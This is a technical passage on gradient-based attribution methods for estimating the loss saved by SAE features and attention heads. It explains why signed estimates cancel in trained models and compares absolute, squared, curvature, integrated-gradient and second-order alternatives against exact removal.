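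They removed heads in order of increasing score from two models, an English-to-French translator and a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove 20% of the translator's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably fell. Pruning in this order worked better than pruning in the order of each head's measured effect when removed alone. This doesn't show that the estimate is better than measuring the change in loss, because the measured effects were changes in translation quality or accuracy, and these were mostly noise. Of the 96 heads in the translator's encoder, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those, the translations improved. A ranking based on removing one head at a time is also not designed for choosing dozens of heads to remove together.

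*Greedy-Gnorm*, a 2026 paper on pruning attention heads, warns that gradient scores become outdated as soon as one head is removed, because the activations and gradients of the remaining heads change. It therefore recomputes the scores after every removal.

### From attribution patching to SAE features

Interpretability researchers reached the same formula from a technique called activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary doing the giving. They then copy one activation from the first run into the second and see how far the answer moves from "John" to "Mary". Each copied activation needs its own forward pass. Nanda's attribution patching estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two activations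 by the gradient:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Here $m$ is the quantity of interest, in this example the gap between the logits of the two names, and the gradient comes from the run that receives the copied activation. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every attention head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. Replacing an activation with zero instead of a value from another prompt also removes the need for the second forward pass. Marks and colleagues use that version on SAE features when they have only a single text. With the loss as $m$, it estimates the loss saved. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the negative log-probability of a token, which is the cross-entropy at that token, as an example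 of such a metric.

Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses, and found that it works fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for a whole residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats high scores as a shortlist to check by ablation. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, that could mean estimating the importance of all of them and then removing the top 200 one at a time, which takes 200 forward passes per batch. This catches features that the estimate ranks too high, but not important features that it ranks below the top 200, because those are never removed. Nanda considers such misses the more serious error when generating hypotheses.

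An early application to SAE features came from Batson, Chen and Jones at Anthropic in March 2024. They gave an 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and scored each feature active on the token "Jordan" in the ninth layer. The score was the feature's activation times the gradient of the gap between the logits of "basketball" and "golf" at the end of the sentence. The formula has no minus sign because a higher gap is better. One feature stood out, and the texts that activated it most contained words such as "layup" and "point guard". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

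The scores also led the researchers to an unexpected finding. Features that respond to the ends of names scored highly for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model can predict tennis from "Serena" alone but needs the full name for the other two. To check, they changed a handful of athletes' surnames to Smith. The model's answer stayed the same in exactly the cases where one of these name features had scored low on the original text. This tests the estimate against a change to the input, though on few examples.

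David Udell had less success with a loss-based version. *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits* (2025) defines a feature's "individual contribution to the loss" as $f \cdot \partial L/\partial f$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy. Because this has no minus sign, a helpful feature gets a negative value. Udell followed the circuit method of Marks and colleagues, kept the features with the largest absolute values at each layer, and checked whether the top one explained GPT-2-small's prediction. It did for two of five prompts. After "Copyright (C", for example, the model gave a closing parenthesis 82% probability, and the top feature promoted closing parentheses. After "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" 95% probability, and the top feature promoted capitalized transition words. The connections from earlier features did not help in either successful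 case.

Udell concluded that features from separate layers cannot be linked into full explanations. The experiment is weaker evidence about the estimate itself, because it compared the top features with human expectations and not with the loss after removing them. A feature can save a lot of loss without singling out the next token. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted the surnames of various Michaels, which Udell counted as a miss. But if such a feature raised the probability of "Jordan" from 0.1% to 5% by favouring twenty surnames equally, it would save ln 50, or 3.9 nats, even though other features would be needed to distinguish among the twenty.

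## Why the average gradient is near zero in a trained model

The first-order estimate can be accurate for one prediction on one text. But importance is an average over many texts, and in a trained model the signed estimates mostly cancel in that average. This happens for important features as well as useless ones, so ranking features by the signed average largely ranks them by noise.

### A calibrated prediction

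Suppose only two tokens can follow a context. The model gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and that token follows nine times out of ten. The slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.1 when it comes next and 0.9 when the other token does. The average slope is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose a feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 to that logit. Without the feature, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.768.

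| What comes next | How often | Measured loss saved (nats) | First-order estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored token | 90% | 0.159 | 0.100 |
| Other token | 10% | −0.841 | −0.900 |
| Average | | 0.0586 | 0 |

Both estimates are too low by 0.0586 nats, which is the feature's entire average reduction in loss. A more important feature, which adds 3 to the logit, reduces the loss by 0.77 nats on average, but its average first-order estimate is also zero.

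If the token follows 90% of the time, predicting it with probability 0.9 gives the lowest average loss. The slope of the loss is zero at that minimum, however steeply the loss rises further away. The slope therefore doesn't show how much the loss will rise when removing the feature moves the model away from the minimum.

### The gate argument

One explanation for the zero starts from the weights. Put a gate $\alpha_i$ on the feature's activation, as Mozer and Smolensky did for units, and take the slope of the average loss with respect to the gate:

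$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the average first-order estimate. If it were not zero, turning the gate slightly up or down would lower the average loss. Training also lowers the average loss, but only by changing weights, so we need to know whether some weight change has the same effect as turning the gate.

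Multiplying an MLP neuron's output by a gate $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights $w$ by $\alpha$, so the slope of the average loss with respect to $\alpha$, at $\alpha = 1$, is $w \cdot \nabla_w \mathbb{E}[L]$. At a minimum of the average loss, $\nabla_w \mathbb{E}[L]$ is zero, so this slope is zero too. The same holds for an attention head, because multiplying its output by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying its output matrix by $\alpha$.

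The argument assumes that training reached a minimum. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, a LessWrong post about measuring how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights, points out that training large models doesn't reach one. The post also argues that directions in weight space that lower the average loss should be hard to find in an extensively trained model. The average gradient should therefore be close to zero, but there is no reason for it to be exactly zero. The claim about directions is an expectation, and the post leaves out the one measurement that would have depended on it.

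Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also shifts the average. If training minimizes the loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, then at the minimum the average first-order estimate for a neuron is $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. This is positive, but it measures the size of the neuron's weights, not how much the neuron helps.

SAE features are a harder case, because no single weight scales them. A feature's activation depends on an activation vector that many layers contribute to, and it passes through a ReLU that exists only in the SAE. Every later layer receives the residual stream through weight matrices, so a joint change to all of these matrices could still mimic a slightly stronger feature, apart from the effects of normalization layers. But the matrices are linear, so the change would also affect tokens where the SAE's ReLU sets the feature to zero. Training therefore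 pushes the average gradient for this change towards zero over all tokens, but the part that comes from tokens where the feature is active can differ from zero.

### The calibration argument

A separate argument does not involve weights at all. Take a single context, and let $q(y)$ be the true frequency of each next token and $p(y)$ the model's probability. The average slope for a feature is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\right] = -\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial f_i} = -\sum_y \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial f_i}$$

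If the model's probabilities are correct, $q(y)/p(y)$ is 1 for every token, which leaves only the slope of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its slope is zero.

A formula for attention heads in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the same point more concrete. It ignores the layers between the head and the output. Applied to a feature, it gives a first-order estimate of

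$$f_i\Big(d_i \cdot u_y - \sum_v p(v)\; d_i \cdot u_v\Big)$$

where $u_v$ is the direction from which the model reads the logit of token $v$. The estimate is the feature's boost to the token that actually came, minus its average boost to all tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. If tokens turn up as often as the model predicts, the two terms are equal on average.

The sum is zero in each context separately, so the average stays at zero however the contexts are weighted. This includes averaging only over tokens where the feature is active, only over its strongest activations, or only over Python code. Effects on later tokens also cancel, as long as the model's prediction at each later token is correct given the text before it.

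This requires more than calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.9 in two equally common contexts, and the token follows 100% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The model is calibrated over the two contexts together, since the token follows 90% of the time. But the average slope is −0.1 in the first context and +0.1 in the second, so a feature that is active in only one of them has a nonzero average slope. The model already has a feature that separates the contexts but does not make full use of it. Training tends to correct this, as far as the weights allow.

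### Where the average is not zero

The estimates cancel only over a representative sample of next tokens. In the example, the feature's first-order estimate is +0.1 when the favored token follows and −0.9 when the other token does, so nothing cancels if a researcher keeps only the first group. Circuit studies often select cases this way. They choose prompts with a known answer, such as the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and measure the effect on that answer. The signed estimate is then informative, but it describes the chosen behavior and depends on how the prompts were selected.

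The average gradient can also move away from zero on unfamiliar text. Suppose the favored token follows only 70% of the time in a new kind of document, but the model still gives it a probability of 0.9. The average slope is now 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.20, so the estimated loss saved is −0.20 nats. The feature does hurt here, since removing it would lower the loss by 0.141 nats.

After post-training, a chatbot's signed averages on web pages may also be far from zero. On text sampled from the model's own probabilities, $q = p$, so the average first-order estimate is zero for any model, even one with random weights. The gate argument also applies to the new objective. If reinforcement learning has reached a maximum of the average reward, the slope of that reward with respect to a gate is zero, provided the weights can reproduce the gate's effect.

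In small samples, the average can differ from zero by chance. The estimates in the calibrated example have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, so an average over 100 active tokens is typically about 0.03 nats from zero, which is half the feature's true saving. Over 10,000 tokens, that distance shrinks to 0.003 nats, so the average settles near zero instead of near the true saving.

### Absolute values

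The same problem arises in network pruning. Molchanov and colleagues write $y$ for activation times slope. After enough training, the average of $y$ tends to zero but its variance does not, so they average $|y|$ over examples instead. If $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|y|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The calibrated example has only two possible values, so the formula gives 0.24 when the actual average is 0.18.

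The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says that using the first-order term "seems odd" given the convincing argument for ignoring it, then attributes its success to the variance.

The absolute score can rank features in the wrong order even when all of them reduce the loss. The score is proportional to a feature's effect on the logit, whereas the loss reduction grows roughly with the square of that effect. Suppose that, in contexts like the one above, feature P adds 0.1 to the logit on 100 tokens and feature Q adds 1 on 5 tokens. P has a total absolute score of 1.8 and Q has 0.9, but P reduces the total loss by only 0.046 nats, while Q reduces it by 0.293.

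*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on pruning attention heads, describes the absolute score as conservative. The sum of several heads' absolute scores is an upper bound on the first-order estimate for removing them together, even when removing one of them would lower the loss. It does not bound the true change in loss. For example, the feature that adds 3 to the logit has an absolute score of 0.54, but removing it raises the loss by 0.77 nats.

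Losing the sign matters less for pruning than for importance, because the aim of pruning is to remove parts without disturbing the network. Molchanov and colleagues removed each feature map from an image classifier in turn and measured the exact change in loss. They then compared two orders for pruning the maps. One started with the lowest signed change, which favors maps whose removal lowers the loss, and the other started with the smallest absolute change. To their surprise, the absolute ranking kept accuracy higher. They attribute this to large changes in either direction accumulating and destabilizing the network.

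Later work on attention heads has mostly kept the absolute value. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses it to score the heads of a language model with 66 billion parameters. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) recomputes it after every pass through the training data. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) computes the score with and without the absolute value at a single step with a known target token. The sign is reliable there because nothing is averaged. A negative slope marks a head that supports the target, and a positive slope marks one that may be harmful.

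### Curvature

If the slope at the lowest point is zero, the next term in Taylor's theorem is the curvature. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used it in 1990 to decide which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. They made three simplifications. They assumed that training had converged, so the first-order term is zero. They treated the loss as quadratic, which removes all higher terms. And they ignored interactions, so that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate effects. The predicted rise in loss from deleting weight $u_k$ is then

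$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For a gate on a feature, the weight is 1 and the estimate is half the curvature. In the calibrated example, the curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the estimate is 0.045 nats against a true saving of 0.0586.

In their network of 2,578 weights, the predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, interactions and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which proposed a successor method, criticizes the neglect of interactions in particular. In the calibrated example, if two features each add 1 to the logit, their estimates add up to 0.09 nats, but removing both raises the loss by 0.294 nats. Including the interaction would raise the estimate to 0.18 nats.

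This method also loses the sign. At a minimum the curvature can't be negative, so every deletion appears to do harm or nothing.

The curvature takes more computation than the slope. Le Cun and colleagues found a way to compute the second derivatives of individual weights with about as much work as an ordinary backward pass. Molchanov and colleagues needed 30 times as long to compute scores from these second derivatives as to compute their own scores, although they thought a better implementation could take only 50% longer. For an SAE feature, we need the curvature along the direction $d_i$. The usual exact method takes extra passes for each feature, as does exact removal.

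### Squared gradients

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, found a way to get the curvature from ordinary slopes. They were shrinking networks that predict where people look in a picture. For a single outcome $y$ and a gate $\alpha$, the second derivative of the loss is

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \ln p(y)}{\partial \alpha^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial \alpha}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p(y)}\frac{\partial^2 p(y)}{\partial \alpha^2}$$

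Averaged over outcomes, the last term vanishes if the model's probabilities are correct, for the same reason as before: the probabilities always add up to 1, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. The average curvature is then the average squared slope, a quantity known as the Fisher information. The estimated loss saved is half the average square of activation times slope:

$$\Delta_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\right)^2\right]$$

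In the calibrated example, the mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which again gives 0.045 nats. The estimate also ranks features P and Q correctly, at 0.045 and 0.225 nats in total. It needs only the ordinary backward pass, and it assumes calibration, the same property that makes the first-order average cancel.

Theis and colleagues also derive the formula from the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. This derivation averages over the model's predicted outcomes instead of the observed ones, so it doesn't assume that the predictions are right. It estimates how much removing the feature changes the predictions, whether or not they improve. But the last step replaces the predicted outcomes with the observed ones, so the result matches the KL divergence only if the two agree.

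The difference shows up on the unfamiliar text, where the favored token follows 70% of the time:

| Estimate (nats) | Familiar text (90%) | Unfamiliar text (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss saved | 0.059 | −0.141 |
| First-order average | 0 | −0.200 |
| Average absolute first-order estimate | 0.180 | 0.340 |
| Half the curvature | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Half the mean squared slope, observed tokens | 0.045 | 0.125 |
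| First-order average plus half the curvature | 0.045 | −0.155 |

On the unfamiliar text, the squared slopes make a harmful feature look almost three times as valuable as before. Only the last row has the right sign in both columns. A researcher could estimate the curvature for every feature at once by sampling the next token from the model's own predictions, running a second backward pass from the loss on that token, and averaging the squared slopes. This leaves out any curvature that the later layers add on their own.

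Theis and colleagues tried including the first-order term and found that it made pruning worse. One likely reason is sampling noise, since they estimated the scores in some experiments from only ten training steps, and the first-order term in a well-trained network may contain more noise than signal. Without a penalty for computation, their method pruned a gaze network about as well as the method of Molchanov and colleagues, which uses absolute values. This is expected if the products have a mean of zero and similar distributions, because ranking by the average absolute value and by the average square then gives the same order.

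### Changing the error function

Mozer and Smolensky measured relevance with the distance to the target instead of its square because the gradients of the squared error were shrinking. Those gradients were not cancelling out, since each input to their networks always had the same right answer.

The same change also prevents cancellation. In the calibrated example, let the error be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the favored token occurs and 0.9 when it doesn't. The slope of this error with respect to the logit is −0.09 in the first case and +0.09 in the second, and the average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is −0.072. To first order, the feature therefore reduces the average error by an estimated 0.072. The true reduction, measured by removing the feature, is 0.106.

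The average is no longer zero because training minimized cross-entropy, not this error, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. As a result, the method gives credit to features that make the model overconfident. A second feature that pushed the probability from 0.9 to 0.961 would reduce the error by 0.049 but raise the cross-entropy by 0.035 nats. The sign of the average therefore shows whether a feature reduces this error, not whether it reduces cross-entropy. The same approach gives a usable slope for other measures that a researcher cares about for their own sake, such as the gap between the logits of two names.

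### Evidence from language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of the cancellation on SAE features in a language model. A simple test would be to compute the signed, absolute and squared totals for every feature, then compare each signed total with the measured effect of removing that feature.

In the comments on *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, wassname described an IA3 trial that improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The gain could be small because the slopes for the multipliers were already near zero at 1, but the trial is indirect evidence at best. In the calibrated example, the best multiplier is exactly 1, so learning it gains nothing, yet setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.0586 nats. Even moving a multiplier to its best value from 10% away would lower the loss by only about 0.0005 nats.

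This explanation is an inference, and wassname did not report the model or the data. The slopes may not be near zero on a new task, so a small gain could also mean that the task was hard or that changing only the multipliers is too limited to help.

Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features in nine language models by the sum of the absolute values of activation times slope, but reported no signed averages. In most of the models, tiles distort both this ranking and the ranking by removal. Gemma-2-9B is more informative because 92% of its top 50 features by removal recur, compared with only 16% of its top 50 by absolute gradient score. If both lists come from the same SAE, they share at most 12 features. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, 94.5% and 46.5% recurred, which still limits the overlap to 26 of 50. In this model, at least, the top features by absolute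 score are a different set from the ones whose removal raises the loss most.

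## How well gradient estimates match real removals

In a trained model, signed first-order estimates cancel when averaged over ordinary text. Even for one feature on one prompt, an estimate is accurate only if the loss changes almost linearly as the feature's activation goes from its actual value to zero. It usually does for features with small effects, but the loss can curve sharply for the features that help a prediction most.

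### Saturation

Suppose only two tokens can come next. Without the feature, the logit of the right token is 1 below that of the wrong token, and the feature adds its activation to the difference:

$$L(f) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(f-1)}\right)$$

With an activation of 4, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.953 and the loss is 0.049 nats. Without the feature, the probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313 nats, so the feature lowers the loss by 1.265 nats. The slope of the loss at an activation of 4 is only −0.047, so the first-order estimate is 4 × 0.047 ≈ 0.19 nats, 15% of the true value.

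The estimate is so low because the slope of the loss is minus the probability that the model gives to the wrong token. The feature has already pushed that probability down to 0.047, so the loss is almost flat there. The slope steepens as the feature weakens, reaching −0.731 at zero activation. With a stronger activation of 8, the true saving rises slightly, to 1.312 nats, but the estimate falls to 0.007. A ranking by estimate would then put this feature below the earlier one that adds 0.2 to the logit and saves 0.022 nats.

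If a feature shifts the logits in proportion to its activation, the first-order estimate can't exceed the amount by which the feature actually reduces the loss. This is because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so its graph never lies below a tangent line. The estimate therefore understates the benefit of helpful features and overstates the harm of harmful ones, and averaging over more tokens does not remove the error.

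### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain predictions in terms of inputs, replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the whole path:

$$\Delta_i = -f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\alpha f_i} d\alpha$$

If only feature $i$ changes along the path, this equals the loss saved exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The remaining error comes from approximating the integral with a few points. In the example, the slopes at four evenly spaced midpoints (activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5) are −0.622, −0.378, −0.182 and −0.076. Their average is −0.315, so the estimate is 1.258 nats, within 1% of the true value. Each point takes a forward pass and a backward pass.

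The estimate also depends on which points are used. Marks and colleagues use ten, starting at the removed state and stopping one step short of the actual activation. In the example, this gives 1.403 nats, which is 11% too high because the points include the steep end of the curve and leave out the flat end.

All the features at a layer can share one set of passes, which reduces the number needed, but only if they shrink together. In the earlier example, two features each add 3 to the logit of the right token. If they shrink together, integrated gradients splits their joint effect of 0.691 nats equally, giving each 0.345, more than seven times its loss saved. This is also each feature's Shapley value in this case. Features at different layers need separate paths because later features depend on earlier ones, so the computation in Marks and colleagues' method grows with both the number of points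 and the number of model steps that must run in sequence.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, scores the connections between a model's components. One version interpolates the model's input, which changes all components together, so one set of passes can score every connection. Because the scores are computed along this shared path, they can differ from the effect of removing one connection.

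*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared EAP-IG with the first-order method on a public benchmark that keeps only the top-scoring connections and runs the model without the rest. EAP-IG recovered more of the model's performance in all six combinations of model and task. On a second measure, which tracks how closely the reduced model's behavior matches the original's, EAP-IG did better in only three of the six. These results concern sets of connections, and a method can choose a good set without accurately estimating the effect of each connection in it.

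### Attention, cancellation and normalization

The loss function is only one source of curvature. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) looked for important components that the first-order method misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They replaced the value of one attention component or neuron with its value on another prompt and measured the change in the negative log-probability of the correct token.

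Many of the misses came from attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its score. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and a change to its key lowers its score by 6. The slope predicts that the weight will fall by 0.06, but it actually falls by 0.79.

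Kramár and colleagues correct the error from the attention softmax by recomputing the softmax exactly after each change to a key or query, then using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes because each key and query belongs to a single head. A residual stream feature feeds the keys and queries of every later head, so the same correction would require recomputing the attention weights in all those heads for each feature.

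Gradient estimates can be very inaccurate when later layers cancel most of a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through later layers is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear approximation overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

The paper's fix, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, if the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any other gives 0.0025. With the paper's scaling, the average is 0.093, which is nearly twice the true effect but large enough for the component to be noticed. Because GradDrop averages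 absolute values, it can't show whether a feature lowers or raises the loss, so it is useful for finding components but not for estimating loss saved.

The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is fairly good. Of the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled there. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less over many prompts. For neurons in that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend the ordinary first-order method.

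AtP\* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues judged it by how well it ranked components, assuming researchers would then measure the top ones directly, and did not check the sizes of the estimates. To check for important components below the cutoff, they patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any component left off the list. For SAE features, the same procedure could bound the largest effect missing from a shortlist of 200.

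Normalization rescales the activation vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer. Suppose a feature contributes a component of length 12 and everything else contributes one of length 5 at right angles to it, so the vector has length 13. After rescaling to length one, the two components have lengths 0.92 and 0.38. Without the feature, they would be 0 and 1.

| | Feature's own part | Everything else |
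|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Without it, exact | 0 | 1 |
| Without it, by the gradient | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Without it, with the divisor held fixed | 0 | 0.38 |

The gradient greatly understates the fall in the feature's own part, because weakening the feature also shrinks the divisor. Nanda recommends holding the divisor fixed during the backward pass, at least for large components. In the example, this gets the feature's own part exactly right but misses the growth of everything else. Kramár and colleagues expect the change to help most with whole residual stream vectors but leave testing this to future work. Most SAE features contribute only a small part of the vector's length, so the problem should affect only unusually strong ones.

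### Second-order corrections

Another repair keeps the gradient at the actual activation and adds the next term of Taylor's theorem. If $\delta$ is the change to the activation vector and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the corrected estimate of the loss saved is

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_x L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

For a feature set to zero, $\delta = -f_i d_i$. Zhang and Wang compute the second term without building the matrix $H$. They run one backward pass to get the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$, and run a second backward pass from the result to get $H\delta$. Using squared gradients avoids the second pass but estimates the curvature only on average.

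Corrections for curvature have to use the curvature of the whole network after the changed component. Some earlier corrections used the curvature of a neuron's own activation function instead. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

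One correction is often not enough. In the saturated example it raises the estimate from 0.190 to 0.551 nats, still less than half the true 1.265. It can also overshoot. Suppose a feature with an activation of 8 raises the right token's logit from 8 below the wrong token's to equal with it. The feature reduces the loss by 7.31 nats. The first-order estimate is 4 nats and the corrected one is 12, which is further from the truth. The correction overshoots because the loss curves most sharply at a tie, and the correction applies that curvature over the whole distance.

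Zhang and Wang's remedy is to divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each. Their bound on the error falls with $K^2$. The saturated example shows how the methods compare:

| Method | Backward passes for this feature | Estimated loss saved (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | 0.190 |
| Second-order, one step | 2 | 0.551 |
| Second-order, two steps | 4 | 1.116 |
| Second-order, four steps | 8 | 1.234 |
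| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | 4 | 1.258 |
| Exact removal | 0 | 1.265 |

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct token as the output. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
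|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

The Pythia row is a real case of overshooting, but the Gemma row is harder to explain. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so a 40% error after ten points suggests that something besides smooth curvature contributes to the error. The estimate and the patching may be changing different things.

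The correction's main drawback for SAE features is the amount of computation it needs. Zhang and Wang count one extra backward pass per component, because a single pass for all components together would mix their separate curvatures with their interactions. Removing a component exactly takes less computation than the corrected estimate, since it needs only one forward pass. The paper reports about 25 GPU-days per task for integrated gradients on models of 8 billion parameters or more, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. But it also reports errors against exact patching on the same models, so exact patching was feasible there too.

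Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components whose first-order estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the first-order estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, the score needs the same second-order term as the correction, so computing it for every component takes most of the computation that the selection is meant to save.

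### Tests on SAE features

Individual SAE features are usually small parts of an activation vector, so the linear approximation should suit them better than it suits whole attention heads. Marks and colleagues checked this in Pythia-70M on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". For each feature and reconstruction error term at each token, they compared the estimated and exact effects on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms.

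The first-order estimates were generally good, but they were too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. An early change passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, which may be why the gradient is less reliable there. Integrated gradients with ten points improved these estimates considerably. Marks and colleagues used it in their main experiments, where the model was small enough to keep the extra computation manageable.

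Zhang and Wang ran a similar check on GPT-2-small, with SAEs of 24,576 features at two layers and 50 prompts from the names task. Across about 2,500 features per layer, the correlation between first-order estimates and true effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The second-order correction removed 81.5% and 85.5% of the average error, but that error was already very small. A few large effects can dominate a correlation, so the estimates for features with small effects may be less accurate. Both tests used closely matched prompts, which probably changes many features less than setting them to zero would.

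Guo and colleagues tested actual removals on a larger scale, in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one residual stream SAE per model. Their eleven tasks cover facts (capitals in two formats, languages, birthplaces and occupations), words (antonyms and last letters), patterns in the prompt (worked examples and the names task) and arithmetic (addition and subtraction). They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. The output was the log-probability of the full answer, in standard deviations for each task. A higher output means a lower loss, so removing a helpful feature has a negative effect.

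For comparison, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's strength at the last token of the prompt. They fitted it to differences between natural prompts, then used its slope to predict the effect of removing the feature. To remove a feature, they set it alone to zero at every token but the first and kept the error term. The analysis needed at least three prompts with the same answer and length, which left seven tasks for GPT-2 and Llama and nine for the Gemma models.

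| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign correct, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Sign correct, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with true effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

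The sign accuracy figures leave out removals with no effect and count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe can score below 50% because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there, even if the feature matters at an earlier token. The large gap in sign accuracy is therefore due more to this probe's use of only the last token than to a weakness of probes in general.

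Gradient estimates are less reliable for the size of a removal's effect than for its sign. The correlation between estimated and actual effects is above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama but about 0.6 in the Gemma models, where the average error is about half that of the probe. In the Turkish example from Gemma-2-9B, the gradient estimate was that removing the 23rd-ranked feature would raise the log-probability of the answer by 0.16 nats, and the actual rise was 0.14.

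Guo and colleagues also tested how far the linear approximation holds by adding features instead of removing them. They moved the activation at the last token slightly forwards and backwards along a feature's direction, and took half the difference between the two outcomes. With steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the gradient gave the correct sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and in each model the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was within 0.1% of 1. This close agreement is expected, because steps this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

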